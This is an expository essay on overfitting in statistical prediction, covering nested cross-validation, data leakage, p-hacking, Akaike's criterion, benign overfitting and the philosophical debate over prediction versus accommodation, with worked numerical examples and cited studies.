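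An unbiased standard error can't be calculated from one run of cross-validation, so Bates and colleagues estimate it by running further cross-validations within the training data. Hawinkel and colleagues built on that method to calculate a standard error for out-of-sample R-squared. Their calculation also accounts for the model's error and the baseline's error, which tend to be correlated because they come from the same outcomes. When they predicted traits of 62 oilseed rape plants from the activity of 5,000 genes, the R-squared for leaf width was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.86. For the number of leaves it was 0.19, but the interval ran from −0.30 to 0.67, so the model might predict well or do much worse than simply predicting the mean.

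### The best of many worthless models

Cross-validation gives a fair estimate of how well a procedure predicts new data, provided the researcher fixed the procedure in advance and did not use the cross-validation scores to choose it.

If 100 models each predict a yes-or-no outcome by tossing a coin, each has a true accuracy of 50%. When a researcher scores them all on the same 100 people, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the highest score will be about 62.5% on average. A single guessing model would score 62% or more only about 1% of the time, so the best model looks impressive to anyone who does not know about the other 99. On new people, it will be right half the time. Testing the models on 1,000 people instead would lower the expected best score to about 54%.

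In this example, the researcher overfits by choosing the model with the best test score, even if no model has seen the test data. The more candidates there are, the higher the best score.

The same thing happens when a researcher chooses predictors first and cross-validates afterwards. *Description, prediction and causation* describes an exercise with 100 cases and 51 unrelated random variables, one of which served as the outcome. The four predictors that explained the most variance gave an R-squared of 0.18 and a very small p-value. If the researcher then cross-validated a regression on those four, the average leverage would be 0.05, so leave-one-out would raise the unexplained share from 0.82 to about 0.91, giving an R-squared of about 0.09. The true value is 0, and the fitted equation would have an R-squared of about −0.18 on new people. Cross-validation corrects for estimating four coefficients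 but not for searching through 50 predictors, because the researcher had already used the data from each held-out fold to pick the four.

### Nested cross-validation and sealed data

The remedy is to treat the choice as part of the procedure and to repeat it every time. Nested cross-validation does this with two loops:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Run a complete cross-validation on the remaining people and use it to choose the predictors, the penalty or the type of model.
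3. Refit the chosen model to all of those remaining people and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and pool the errors.

The choice may differ from one outer fold to the next. That is acceptable, because the score describes the whole routine of searching and fitting. Applied to the 100 coin-tossing models, it would average 50%. The cost is computation: with ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 100 candidates, the researcher fits 10,000 models and then refits ten. (Bates and colleagues also use the name "nested cross-validation" for their method of computing standard errors, which serves a different purpose.)

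Researchers often do some of the selection or tuning outside the cross-validation. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a systematic review, found that for only 25 of 110 cross-validated models had they either done all of it inside or fixed the predictors beforehand.

Nested cross-validation covers only the choices that a researcher can write into a program, which excludes decisions such as dropping a questionnaire after looking at some plots. A sealed hold-out set can deal with those decisions too, provided that nobody uses it until the model is final. *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, part of an exchange about predicting behaviour from brain scans, describes a biomarker competition in which cross-validated results improved the longer researchers worked with the data. Yet the models with the best cross-validated results did worse on data that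 the organisers had held back.

A held-out test set loses value if a researcher sees a poor result, changes the model and tests it again, because the test data have then begun to act as training data. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which, as Roth explains, allows repeated queries but controls how much information they release. A simpler rule is to use the test set once and report the result whatever it is.

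### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model before the test. Using the test cases to help choose predictors is one form. A milder form, and the standard textbook example, is standardising each predictor (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) before splitting the data. The test cases then influence the mean and standard deviation that the model uses.

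Standardising the data before splitting it is a mistake, but usually a harmless one. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran the same models with and without particular errors on eight data sets. Standardising before the split changed AUC by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Selecting predictors before the split, from sets padded with random noise, added 1.9 points, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data added 1.5. In Roth's much larger comparison, standardising also had little effect, never changing AUC by more than half a point. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores added 4 points on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds added 4.5. The seed effect had disappeared by the time samples reached 5,000 cases.

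The difference makes sense because a mean hardly changes when a few more people contribute to it and contains no information about their outcomes, whereas selection uses the outcomes directly. However, every row in both studies' data was a separate case, and leakage can be far worse when several rows come from one person.

Studies that try to detect schizophrenia from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, commonly cut each recording into segments a few seconds long. If the segments are split at random, the same person appears in both the training and the test data, and a model can succeed by recognising that person's patterns without detecting the illness. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, found that about 65% of 95 papers made this error or selected predictors before splitting the data. The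 median best accuracy was 97% in papers with either error and 86% in papers with neither. Because the papers also differed in other ways, Racz and Csukly compared the two ways of splitting themselves. On one data set of 28 people, a model based on decision trees was 97% accurate when they split by segment and 65% when they split by person. The right unit to hold out depends on the claim, and for some claims it is a whole stimulus or a whole study.

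Leakage also affects reviews that pool many results. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, re-examined a meta-analysis on predicting who will respond to treatment for depression. They found signs of leakage in at least 20 (45%) of the brain-imaging studies. The original analysis had estimated the diagnostic odds ratio, which is 1 for a useless test, at about 12.6 for imaging and 5.1 for clinical information such as symptoms. Without the suspect studies, the estimates were about 7.5 and 3.7. Imaging still had an advantage, but it was smaller and less certain (p = 0.04).

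In the broadest count of leakage, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update, in May 2024. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found problems, and some of those reviews examined a single paper. The list also counts papers that had no test data and reported in-sample fit as if it were predictive accuracy. A 2001 review of research on family relations found this in all 15 papers it examined.

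### P-hacking as overfitting

Yarkoni and Westfall argue that p-hacking is a form of overfitting by the researcher, which they call "procedural overfitting". A researcher who is free to choose among outcome measures, covariates and rules for excluding participants can fit noise just as a flexible curve does. They cite simulations by Simmons and colleagues in which a moderate amount of this freedom produced false-positive rates above 60%. They also cite a survey in which 56% of psychologists admitted to checking their results before deciding whether to collect more data, and 38% to deciding on exclusions after seeing how they would affect the results.

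The comparison between least squares and p-hacking is sound in the most important respect, because both select an analysis for its performance on one sample, and that performance then shrinks in the next. But least squares minimises squared errors, whereas a p-hacker looks for a small p-value on one coefficient, which is possible even when the model predicts almost nothing.

One protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the data and so give up the freedom to choose an analysis based on the results. Another is to hold out some of the data, which lets researchers explore the rest freely and then test what they found on the held-out part.

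Preregistration has the advantage of using the whole sample for the final test. Suppose the true correlation between two measures is 0.3. A study of 100 people has about an 86% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. If the researcher explores half the sample and tests the other half, the chance falls to about 56%. That may be too large a drop for an expensive experiment with few participants.

But preregistration does not prevent overfitting in the estimation itself. In the study with 50 people and 20 predictors, a researcher could follow a registered plan exactly and still report an R-squared of 0.45 for an equation whose expected R-squared on new people is −0.64. Testing the equation on held-out data would reveal this problem, as well as any overfitting from flexible choices that the plan had failed to rule out.

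A researcher can change the number of folds or the random split in cross-validation until the score improves. *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection* compares this to p-hacking and suggests preregistering the cross-validation procedure. With enough participants, a researcher can combine preregistration with a separate test set by exploring the training data freely, then registering the finished equation and the scoring rule before opening the test data.

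## Simplicity and predictive accuracy

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data about equally well, but philosophers have struggled to explain why simplicity should count as evidence. One answer is that nature is simple, but nobody has shown that it is. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories …*, Forster and Sober (1994) instead used a theorem published by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike in 1973 to argue that if two models fit equally well, the simpler one can be expected to predict better. A researcher can estimate how much better from the data used to fit the models, without setting any aside.

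### Akaike's theorem

The theorem is about families of hypotheses, such as all straight lines y = a + bx, and not about single hypotheses such as y = 2 + 3x. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data, and researchers usually work with its logarithm. To predict with a family, a researcher finds the member with the highest likelihood and applies it to new data. The predictive accuracy of a family M is the log-likelihood its best-fitting member would have on new data, averaged over all the data sets that the same source might produce:

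$$A(M)=E_y\,E_x\big[\log P(x\mid\hat\theta(y))\big]$$

Here y is the data set used for fitting, x is a new data set of the same size and $\hat\theta(y)$ stands for the parameter values that fit y best. Akaike proved that, in large samples, an approximately unbiased estimate of A(M) is

$$\log P(y\mid\hat\theta(y))-k$$

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Software usually multiplies this by −2 and reports the result as AIC, so that lower values are better.

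Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, uses coin tosses to explain why the correction is exactly 1 per parameter. Suppose 100 tosses of a fair coin give 55 heads. The true hypothesis, a 50% chance of heads, has a log-likelihood of −69.31. The best-fitting hypothesis, a 55% chance, has −68.81, which is 0.50 higher. On further sets of 100 tosses, the 55% hypothesis would average −69.82, which is 0.50 worse than the truth. Because 55 heads is one standard deviation from the expected 50, these are also the average gain and loss over all possible samples. On average, then, a fitted parameter scores half a unit above the truth on its own data and half a unit below it on new data, a total difference of 1. Half of the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample R-squared likewise comes from the gain on the original data, and half from the loss on new data.

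*Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (Sober, 2002) lists several assumptions of the proof. It assumes that distance from the truth is measured by the Kullback-Leibler distance, which log-likelihood estimates, that parameter estimates would be normally distributed over repeated samples, and that new data come from the same source as the old. This last assumption means that both the relation between x and y and the way the values of x arise stay the same. Norton adds that the true hypothesis must belong to the family.

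### A line against a polynomial

The five-point example illustrates the correction. If the researcher knows that the noise variance is 0.25 and treats the errors as normal, the log-likelihood is minus the sum of squared errors divided by 0.5, plus a constant that is the same for every family. The last column gives the real predictive accuracy for new measurements at the same five values of x.

| Family | Squared errors | Log-likelihood | Parameters | Akaike's estimate | Predictive accuracy |
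|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (the mean) | 11.2 | −22.4 | 1 | −23.4 | −23.0 |
| Straight line | 1.2 | −2.4 | 2 | −4.4 | −3.5 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

The polynomial has the highest log-likelihood, but after the correction the line comes out ahead, as it should.

Five points are far too few for a theorem about large samples, and the correction works here only because the noise variance is known. If the researcher had to estimate the variance from the same data, the estimate for the polynomial would be zero, because it fits every point exactly. Its likelihood would then be infinite, and it would be selected however large a finite penalty was applied. Cavanaugh and Neath (2019) warn in *The Akaike information criterion* that the penalty is often much too small when the number of parameters is around half the number of cases. For the study with 50 people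 and 20 predictors, the penalty on the predictors should be about twice what AIC applies.

### Why a false model can predict better

Forster and Sober's argument for preferring simple models does not depend on nature being simple. A complex model is still preferable if its improvement in fit exceeds the penalty for its added complexity.

The argument also explains why scientists often keep using hypotheses they know are false. Sober's example is the hypothesis that two large populations of corn plants have exactly the same mean height, which nobody could believe. Suppose a sample from one population averages 62 inches and an equally large sample from the other averages 64. A researcher who assumes equal means will predict 63 inches for both, and one who allows them to differ will predict 62 and 64. The single mean is expected to predict better whenever the true difference is smaller than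 the standard error of the difference between the samples, because its bias then adds less error than its lower variance removes.

Norton, by contrast, thinks that the criterion really aims at the truth and that describing its goal as predictive accuracy is too modest. The corn example counts against this, since a family that excludes the truth can deserve the better score. Sober thinks researchers should judge families by how well they predict, but can judge a fitted hypothesis by how close it comes to the truth.

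### Choosing the curve after seeing the data

Forster and Sober themselves raised what they call the subfamily problem, which would let anyone defeat the criterion. A researcher could fit the fourth-degree polynomial to the five points, fix its coefficients at the fitted values, and declare a new family that contains only that curve. This family has no adjustable parameters, so it gets no penalty. Its score is 0, compared with −4.4 for the straight line, although its real predictive accuracy is still −5.

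They reply with a comparison to a kitchen scale. Suppose someone weighs an object and then tosses a coin, adding 10 kg to the reading for heads and subtracting 10 kg for tails. The procedure gives the right weight on average, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that this result is too high. They argue that the score of a one-member family may likewise be unbiased over many data sets but still too high when the family has few parameters and fits remarkably well.

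Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, object that this reply would also seem to count against a good theory. Suppose a physicist had derived one exact curve from theory before the experiment, and the data then matched it. That curve would also have no free parameters and an excellent fit, yet its success would be impressive. To solve this problem, they require that each candidate be considered for a reason independent of the current data.

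They tested the difference on ten million simulated data sets of 100 points each. When they fitted a cubic to each data set and treated the fitted curve as a family of its own, its score was too high by an average of 4.0, or 1 for each of the cubic's four parameters. They also scored a curve that was close to the truth and fixed in advance. In the data sets where it nearly coincided with the best-fitting cubic, its score was too high by only 0.43 on average. The fitted curve's advantage over the cubic family was therefore entirely spurious, while most of the fixed curve's advantage was real.

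This solution seems right, but it means that AIC, like adjusted R-squared, can't correct for choices a researcher made after seeing the data. Adding candidate models without good reason causes a similar problem. Fatollahi and Alishahi show that the best AIC score among many models is biased in the model's favour, just as the best of 100 coin-tossing models looked better than chance.

### Kepler's law and a quartic

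Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, argue that good evidence for a theory can involve more than predictive accuracy. They compare Kepler's third law with a quartic (a fourth-degree polynomial) fitted to the six planets known to Newton. Kepler's law says that a planet's period is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 3/2.

A least-squares quartic fitted to their figures gives all six periods to within a day. Kepler's law, with its constant set by the earth's orbit, misses Saturn's period by about six weeks. If the only new data were more measurements of the same six planets, the quartic would predict them better. But at seven times the earth's distance from the sun, between Jupiter and Saturn, the quartic is wrong by more than three months. For Uranus, discovered in 1781, it gives a period of about 170 years, while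 Kepler's law gives the correct 84 years.

Akaike's theorem does not reveal this weakness, because it concerns repetitions of the same experiment. Myrvold and Harper think that Newton had a better reason to trust the law at other distances. Under an inverse-square force, each planet's orbit provides a separate measurement of the sun's pull, and the six measurements agree to within 1% when converted to the same distance. The planets' elliptical orbits also show no significant rotation, which independently supports the inverse-square rule. The quartic's coefficients, by contrast, are not measurements of anything physical. Halley's comet later travelled through distances that none of the six planets had covered, and its return in 1759 confirmed the inverse-square law there too.

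Norton replies that failed extrapolation is no objection to AIC, because the method cannot find a truth that lies outside the families considered. This defends the theorem but also concedes Myrvold and Harper's main point. AIC estimates accuracy for new cases of the same kind, and trusting a theory's predictions about new kinds of cases requires a separate justification.

### Is simplicity doing the work?

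Norton's own criticism is that simplicity plays no part in the derivation. Akaike asked which estimates would perform best on average over all the data a source might produce, and the penalty followed from assumptions about that source. Readers interpreted k as a measure of complexity only afterwards. In Norton's view, appeals to simplicity always stand in for background facts of this sort, so the theorem cannot support a general rule in favour of simple theories. For example, it does not help us choose between the theories of Copernicus and Ptolemy, because noise was not the essential issue there.

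Sober's position is closer to this than it first appears, because he also says that the theorem's assumptions are empirical claims about the problem at hand, and concludes that simplicity is an empirical consideration. Norton is probably right that the theorem gives no support to simplicity in general, but he overstates the importance of the assumption that the truth belongs to the family. In the five-point example, the constant model is false, but the correction of 1 per parameter is still exactly right on average when the noise variance is known. Cavanaugh and Neath also note that in large samples AIC selects the model that predicts best even if none of the candidates is true.

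### AIC, BIC and minimum description length

The right penalty depends on the researcher's aim. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978, approximates the probability that each candidate is the true model. On the scale used above, its penalty is (k/2) log n for n observations, which exceeds AIC's penalty of k when n is at least 8.

For 100 coin tosses, AIC favours the fair-coin hypothesis if there are between 43 and 57 heads, and BIC favours it between 40 and 60. For 10,000 tosses, the range is 4,930 to 5,070 for AIC and 4,849 to 5,151 for BIC. If the coin is fair, AIC will wrongly reject that hypothesis about 16% of the time in any large sample, whereas BIC's error rate falls towards zero as the sample grows. But if the true chance of heads is 51%, BIC will usually keep the fair-coin hypothesis after 10,000 tosses, even though the chance estimated from the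 tosses would predict better. Cavanaugh and Neath therefore suggest AIC for prediction and BIC for describing which factors matter most.

Minimum description length, or MDL, treats model selection as data compression. The best model is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data, including a description of the model itself. A commentary on Yarkoni's article about generalisability recommends it as a protection against overfitting and gives a small example. There are 512 possible sequences of nine binary digits, but only 84 of them have twice as many 1s as 0s. Once the rule is known, picking out one sequence takes about 6.4 binary digits instead of nine. Stating the rule also takes space, so it pays off only if it saves more than it costs. This deals with the subfamily problem as well, because a curve chosen after seeing the data still needs a long description of its coefficients.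 (Dowe, Gardner and Oppy defend a related Bayesian method, minimum message length, against Forster and Sober's approach.)

The commentary's case for MDL is that counting parameters can miss differences in flexibility. Preacher fitted competing psychological models with equal numbers of parameters to 10,000 random correlation matrices, and some fitted consistently better than others. Bonifay and Cai found that the bifactor model, in which each test item reflects one general trait and one narrower trait, fits an unusually wide range of random data, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. AIC gives models with the same number of parameters the same penalty, whereas MDL can account for the range of data each could fit. However, the exact MDL calculation is often intractable.

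### More parameters than people

Predictive accuracy is harder to judge from the number of parameters when a model has more parameters than data points. Such models, including large neural networks and ordinary least squares regressions, can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well.

Suppose the outcomes of 50 people are pure noise around a known mean, and every predictor is a column of random numbers with the same variance. With 50 or more predictors, least squares can fit the outcomes exactly, and with more than 50 it can do so in infinitely many ways. A common rule is to choose the exact fit whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. For normally distributed predictors, the expected results are:

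| Predictors | In-sample R-squared | Out-of-sample R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| 40 | 0.80 | −4.4 |
| 48 | 0.96 | −48 |
| 52 | 1 | −50 |
| 60 | 1 | −5.6 |
| 100 | 1 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 | −0.005 |

With about 50 predictors, an exact or nearly exact fit requires very large coefficients, which ruin the predictions for new people. A model with 10,000 predictors can instead spread the noise over thousands of tiny coefficients, whose effects mostly cancel out when it predicts for a new person.

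If the early predictors contained some signal, the error on new data could fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that once many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, the training error no longer distinguishes between them.

In the table, the largest model merely does no harm, but an exact fit can also predict well. Suppose one real predictor explains half the variance in the outcome, and the researcher adds 10,000 columns of random numbers, each with a hundredth of the real predictor's standard deviation. The random columns can absorb any set of errors $e_i$ left by the real predictor, and the sum of their squared coefficients is then about $\sum e_i^2/\kappa$, where κ is their total variance. If b is the real predictor's coefficient, choosing the smallest coefficients overall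 means minimising

$$b^2+\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_i e_i^2$$

Multiplying this by κ gives the formula for ridge regression with penalty κ. Here κ is 1, which is a light penalty for 50 people. Statisticians call the result benign overfitting, because the model's in-sample R-squared is 1 but its expected out-of-sample R-squared is about 0.49, almost the same as for a regression on the real predictor alone.

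The term "benign overfitting" sounds contradictory because "overfitting" can mean fitting the noise in a sample or predicting worse as a result. The fourth-degree polynomial does both, but the model with 10,000 random columns fits all the noise and loses almost no accuracy. The conference abstract *What is overfitting?* similarly distinguishes a large gap between training and test error from predicting worse than a simpler model would. It argues that benign overfitting is puzzling only to people who expect simpler models to generalise better.

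Counting parameters is no guide here, since a penalty of 10,001 would rule out a model that predicts about as well as a regression with one coefficient. Some researchers have tried to preserve the link between simplicity and prediction by measuring simplicity differently. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine, and attributes double descent to the rise and fall of this quantity. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) plots test error against an effective number of parameters, which turns double descent back into a single U-shaped curve for decision trees, boosting and a form of linear regression. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) offers a broader philosophical justification for regularisation, which need not remove any parameters.

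Held-out error avoids the problem of defining simplicity. A researcher who tested both models on enough new people would find them about equally accurate, whatever their parameter counts. (The leave-one-out shortcut fails when every training error is zero, but refitting the model without each person still works.)

Belot, in *Sober as a Judge*, uses cross-validation to challenge Sober's view that parsimony is relevant to prediction. For a wide class of problems, AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation select the same model once the sample is large enough. Belot argues that if AIC's success shows that the number of parameters matters, the equal success of cross-validation, which ignores that number, should show that it doesn't matter. Both results are consistent with a more modest conclusion, that the number of parameters helps to estimate error on new data when it reflects how much noise the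 fitting procedure can absorb and pass on to its predictions. This is the case for least squares with a few predictors chosen in advance. Otherwise, a researcher can still measure the error directly.

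## Predicting data versus accommodating it

Suppose two researchers publish the same equation, and it fits the same 200 observations. One researcher used all 200 to build it, while the other used 100 and then predicted the remaining 100. Many readers would trust the second researcher's equation more, because it passed a test that it could have failed. But the equation and the data are the same in both cases, so the logical relation between them must be the same. Preferring the second researcher's equation also seems to reward using less evidence, although scientists normally think it better to use all the evidence they have.

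Philosophers contrast predicting data with accommodating them, which means building or adjusting a theory to fit data already known. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether the difference matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes were "calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He suggested that people believe in it because a theorist who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason provides the extra support.

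In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it and then announces the same result as a prediction. If Mill and Keynes are right, she has lied only about an incidental detail, but most scientists would probably say she had exaggerated her evidence.

### Predicting old data

In the temporal sense, a theory predicts a result only if nobody knew the result when the theorist built the theory. This oddly makes the strength of evidence depend on when the result became known. Well before Einstein published general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein's theory gives the right rate, and most accounts hold that he did not use the figure to construct it. Philosophers now usually count this as a prediction because, on their definition, a theory predicts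 any data that the theorist did not use to build it, however old the data are.

Held-out data are predicted only in this later sense. A researcher can record all five points in the earlier example, lock one away and predict it from the other four, even though it has already been measured. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a theorist used a known result, and a theorist may tailor a theory to it without noticing. Sealing the data before anyone sees them removes this doubt.

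### Does prediction itself add support?

Strong predictivism holds that prediction is intrinsically better than accommodation, so the same data support a theory more strongly merely because the theorist did not use them to build it. Weak predictivism holds that successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more credible, such as a reliable method.

Data can support a hypothesis that was built to accommodate them, although a few philosophers have denied that they ever do. Hitchcock and Sober (2004) give a simple counterexample in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Marsha lays a tape measure along her desk, reads off 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. The measurement strongly supports her hypothesis, even though she built the hypothesis from it.

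The case for weak predictivism often starts from a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads on the next toss. Another person announces the same sequence of 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher argues that the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

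Marc Lange changed one detail of the example, making the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. If both people expect the pattern to continue, it hardly matters who saw the results first, because anyone can see from the sequence itself that something ties the tosses together. This counts against strong predictivism, because one person has still predicted the results and the other has still accommodated them.

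Eric Barnes pointed out that the number of people guessing matters too. If a million people each guessed 20 tosses, about one would get every toss right by luck. That person would be in the same position as the best of the 100 coin-tossing models.

### Penny and Annie

Hitchcock and Sober's own argument concerns overfitting. Two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator, end up with the same data. Penny proposes a theory after seeing only the first part and then predicts the second part accurately. Annie sees everything before she proposes a theory. If the theories are curves, the argument for preferring Penny's runs as follows:

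1. An overfitted curve tends to predict new data worse.
2. Penny's success is therefore more probable if she balanced simplicity against fit than if she overfitted the first part of the data. This makes it evidence that she struck a balance.
3. Annie's close fit to the second part is not evidence of balance, because an overfitted curve would fit it at least as well.
4. Readers who know nothing else about the two curves should therefore expect Penny's to predict future data better.

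This is a form of weak predictivism, and the advantage of prediction over accommodation depends on what readers know. It disappears if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if readers can compare the two theories using Akaike's estimate of predictive accuracy. It also disappears if readers know that Annie guarded against overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober would then prefer Annie's theory, because she used more data.

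In the five-point example, suppose Penny fits a straight line to the first four points and predicts the fifth, while Annie fits either a line or the fourth-degree polynomial to all five. For new measurements at the same five values of x, the expected squared error is 0.425 for Penny's line, 0.35 for Annie's line and 0.5 for Annie's polynomial. A reader who knows that Penny fitted a line, and thinks Annie equally likely to have chosen the line or the polynomial, should expect an error of 0.425 from each of them. A reader who thinks Annie more likely to have chosen the polynomial should prefer Penny's line.

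### How much one successful prediction reveals

Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, finds no good reason to accept one of the two likelihood inequalities that the argument depends on. A likelihood inequality states that an observation is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Such a claim can sound obvious and still be false, or the difference in probability can be too small to matter much.

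We can calculate the inequality about Penny's success exactly for the five points. If she overfitted the four points she saw, she would have used a cubic, which can pass through all four. The table gives the chance, over all possible combinations of measurement errors, that each method would predict the missing point at least as accurately as Penny's line does.

| Missing point | Error of Penny's line | Chance of doing as well with a line | Chance of doing as well with a cubic |
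|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 1.0 | 88% | 19% |
| x = 3 | 0.5 | 69% | 63% |

Predicting the point at x = 5 is a demanding test, because a cubic that has fitted noise predicts badly beyond the range of its data. The cubic would have predicted −2.5 here, but the measurement was 5.5. A reader who had thought the line and the cubic equally likely should now be 82% confident that Penny used a line. If she had instead left out x = 3 and predicted it from its neighbours, her success would raise that confidence only from 50% to 52%.

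The inequality can reverse. If success at x = 3 meant an error below 0.4, the cubic would succeed 38% of the time and the line 31%. This happens only because every measurement in the example is wrong by exactly half a unit. With normally distributed errors, the line would keep a small advantage. Lee's doubt is therefore reasonable, at least as a warning against assuming that any successful prediction is good evidence of a careful method. A single easy prediction provides very little evidence, although many together could provide much more.

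### Does prediction cure the faults of accommodation?

Philosophers associate accommodation with other faults besides overfitting. Peter Lipton worried about fudging, in which theorists change a theory to fit an awkward result without noticing how unnatural the changes are. Deborah Mayo worried about researchers who search through many variables and then present whatever chance correlation they find as their hypothesis.

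Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, examines all three faults and concludes that they give prediction no general or substantial advantage. Penny's advantage depends on the model and methods being hidden, but readers of a scientific paper can usually see both. The risk of overfitting also falls as samples grow, and a researcher who holds back no data has a larger sample to fit.

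In Syrjänen's main example, two research groups each independently gather a data set of 200 observations. Researcher A fits and cross-validates a model on one set, then uses it to predict the other reasonably well. Researcher B fits and cross-validates a model on the combined data. If the two models are about equally simple, Syrjänen sees no good reason to prefer A's and some reason to prefer B's.

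The benefit of the extra data may be small. For a regression with five normally distributed predictors, the expected squared error on new people is about 3.1% above the noise variance when the researcher fits the model to 200 people, and 1.5% above it with 400. These figures assume that both data sets come from the same population, and A's prediction is useful mainly for checking that assumption.

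Syrjänen cites a case where the assumption failed. Liem and colleagues predicted people's ages from brain scans, with a typical cross-validated error of about four years. On scans from another country and a different scanner, the error was twice as large. It fell when the researchers added some of the new scans to the training data, and Syrjänen takes this as a reason to accommodate more varied data. The remedy was sensible, but the researchers discovered the problem by predicting the new scans before training on any of them. If they had pooled all the scans at the start and split them at random, every training set would have contained both kinds, and the cross-validated error would not have shown how badly a model trained on one source performed on the other. Researcher B could avoid this by holding out each whole data set in turn. Syrjänen is right that nobody needs to give up the data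 permanently, but B still has to use one source to predict the other.

Douglas and Magnus defend prediction on similar grounds. Akaike's method depends on assumptions it cannot check, and someone has to decide which families of curves to consider. A successful prediction gives some assurance that these judgements were sound. Syrjänen replies that cross-validation needs fewer assumptions. It does need fewer about the shape of the curve and the noise, but ordinary cross-validation still assumes that future cases will resemble the present sample.

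Syrjänen argues that the danger of searching for correlations depends on how well background knowledge can expose a false result. Few psychologists, for example, would believe a survey finding that people who are more confident in their abilities are also more indecisive. Physicists can rule out many more chance findings, because physics has general theories that limit which hypotheses are plausible. Syrjänen acknowledges that psychology has fewer such theories, so Mayo's worry still applies there, and preregistration addresses it directly.

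### Why accommodated data may be more trustworthy

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodated data are, other things being equal, more likely to be accurate than predicted data. The argument drops philosophers' usual assumption that the data are beyond doubt. Scientists who have announced a prediction have a motive to make the data agree with it, which they cannot have before they form a hypothesis. If they form the hypothesis after collecting the data, they can honestly adjust it to whatever they find.

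To get from the accuracy of the data to the probability of the hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule called Jeffrey conditionalisation, which applies when evidence is uncertain:

$$P_{new}(H)=P(H\mid D)\,P_{new}(D)+P(H\mid \text{not }D)\,P_{new}(\text{not }D)$$

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. A reader who is 98% sure that accommodated data are accurate should give the hypothesis a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for a reader who is only 90% sure that predicted data are accurate.

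Dellsén's examples include deliberate fraud, such as the semiconductor experiments that the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön fabricated, but also an apparently honest mistake. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which supposedly made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists then said they had seen the effect, although N-rays do not exist. The observers knew what they were supposed to see, and they judged small changes in brightness by eye, so their expectations could easily influence what they saw. Someone who recorded the sparks without knowing about N-rays would have had no reason to expect them to brighten.

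The argument is convincing for N-rays but weaker for much of psychology. A psychologist with no hypothesis in advance is not under pressure to find one particular result, but may still need a publishable one. They could exclude participants until some correlation becomes statistically significant, and then build a hypothesis around it. That hypothesis would accommodate distorted data.

Einstein had no control over the records of Mercury's orbit, and a predictor can avoid the problem in the same way. If another team collects the test data and releases them only after a researcher has submitted a finished equation, the researcher cannot alter the data, and the team has no stake in the equation. Dellsén accepts that prediction and accommodation can have different advantages in the same case, and this arrangement combines the main ones.

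### What held-out data add to a full report

Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when the methods fail to guard against overfitting. Suppose that, before seeing any outcomes, a researcher writes a program that carries out every step of the modelling, including the choice of predictors, and later publishes it with the data. Readers can then cross-validate the whole procedure. A random hold-out from the same sample would add little to their estimate of how well the procedure works on average for similar people.

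Even with a complete report, readers cannot tell how lucky the researcher was with one sample. Bates and colleagues showed that cross-validation mainly measures how well the fitting procedure performs on average across samples, rather than how well the equation fitted to one sample performs. A clinic that plans to use that equation would therefore still need to test it on new patients.

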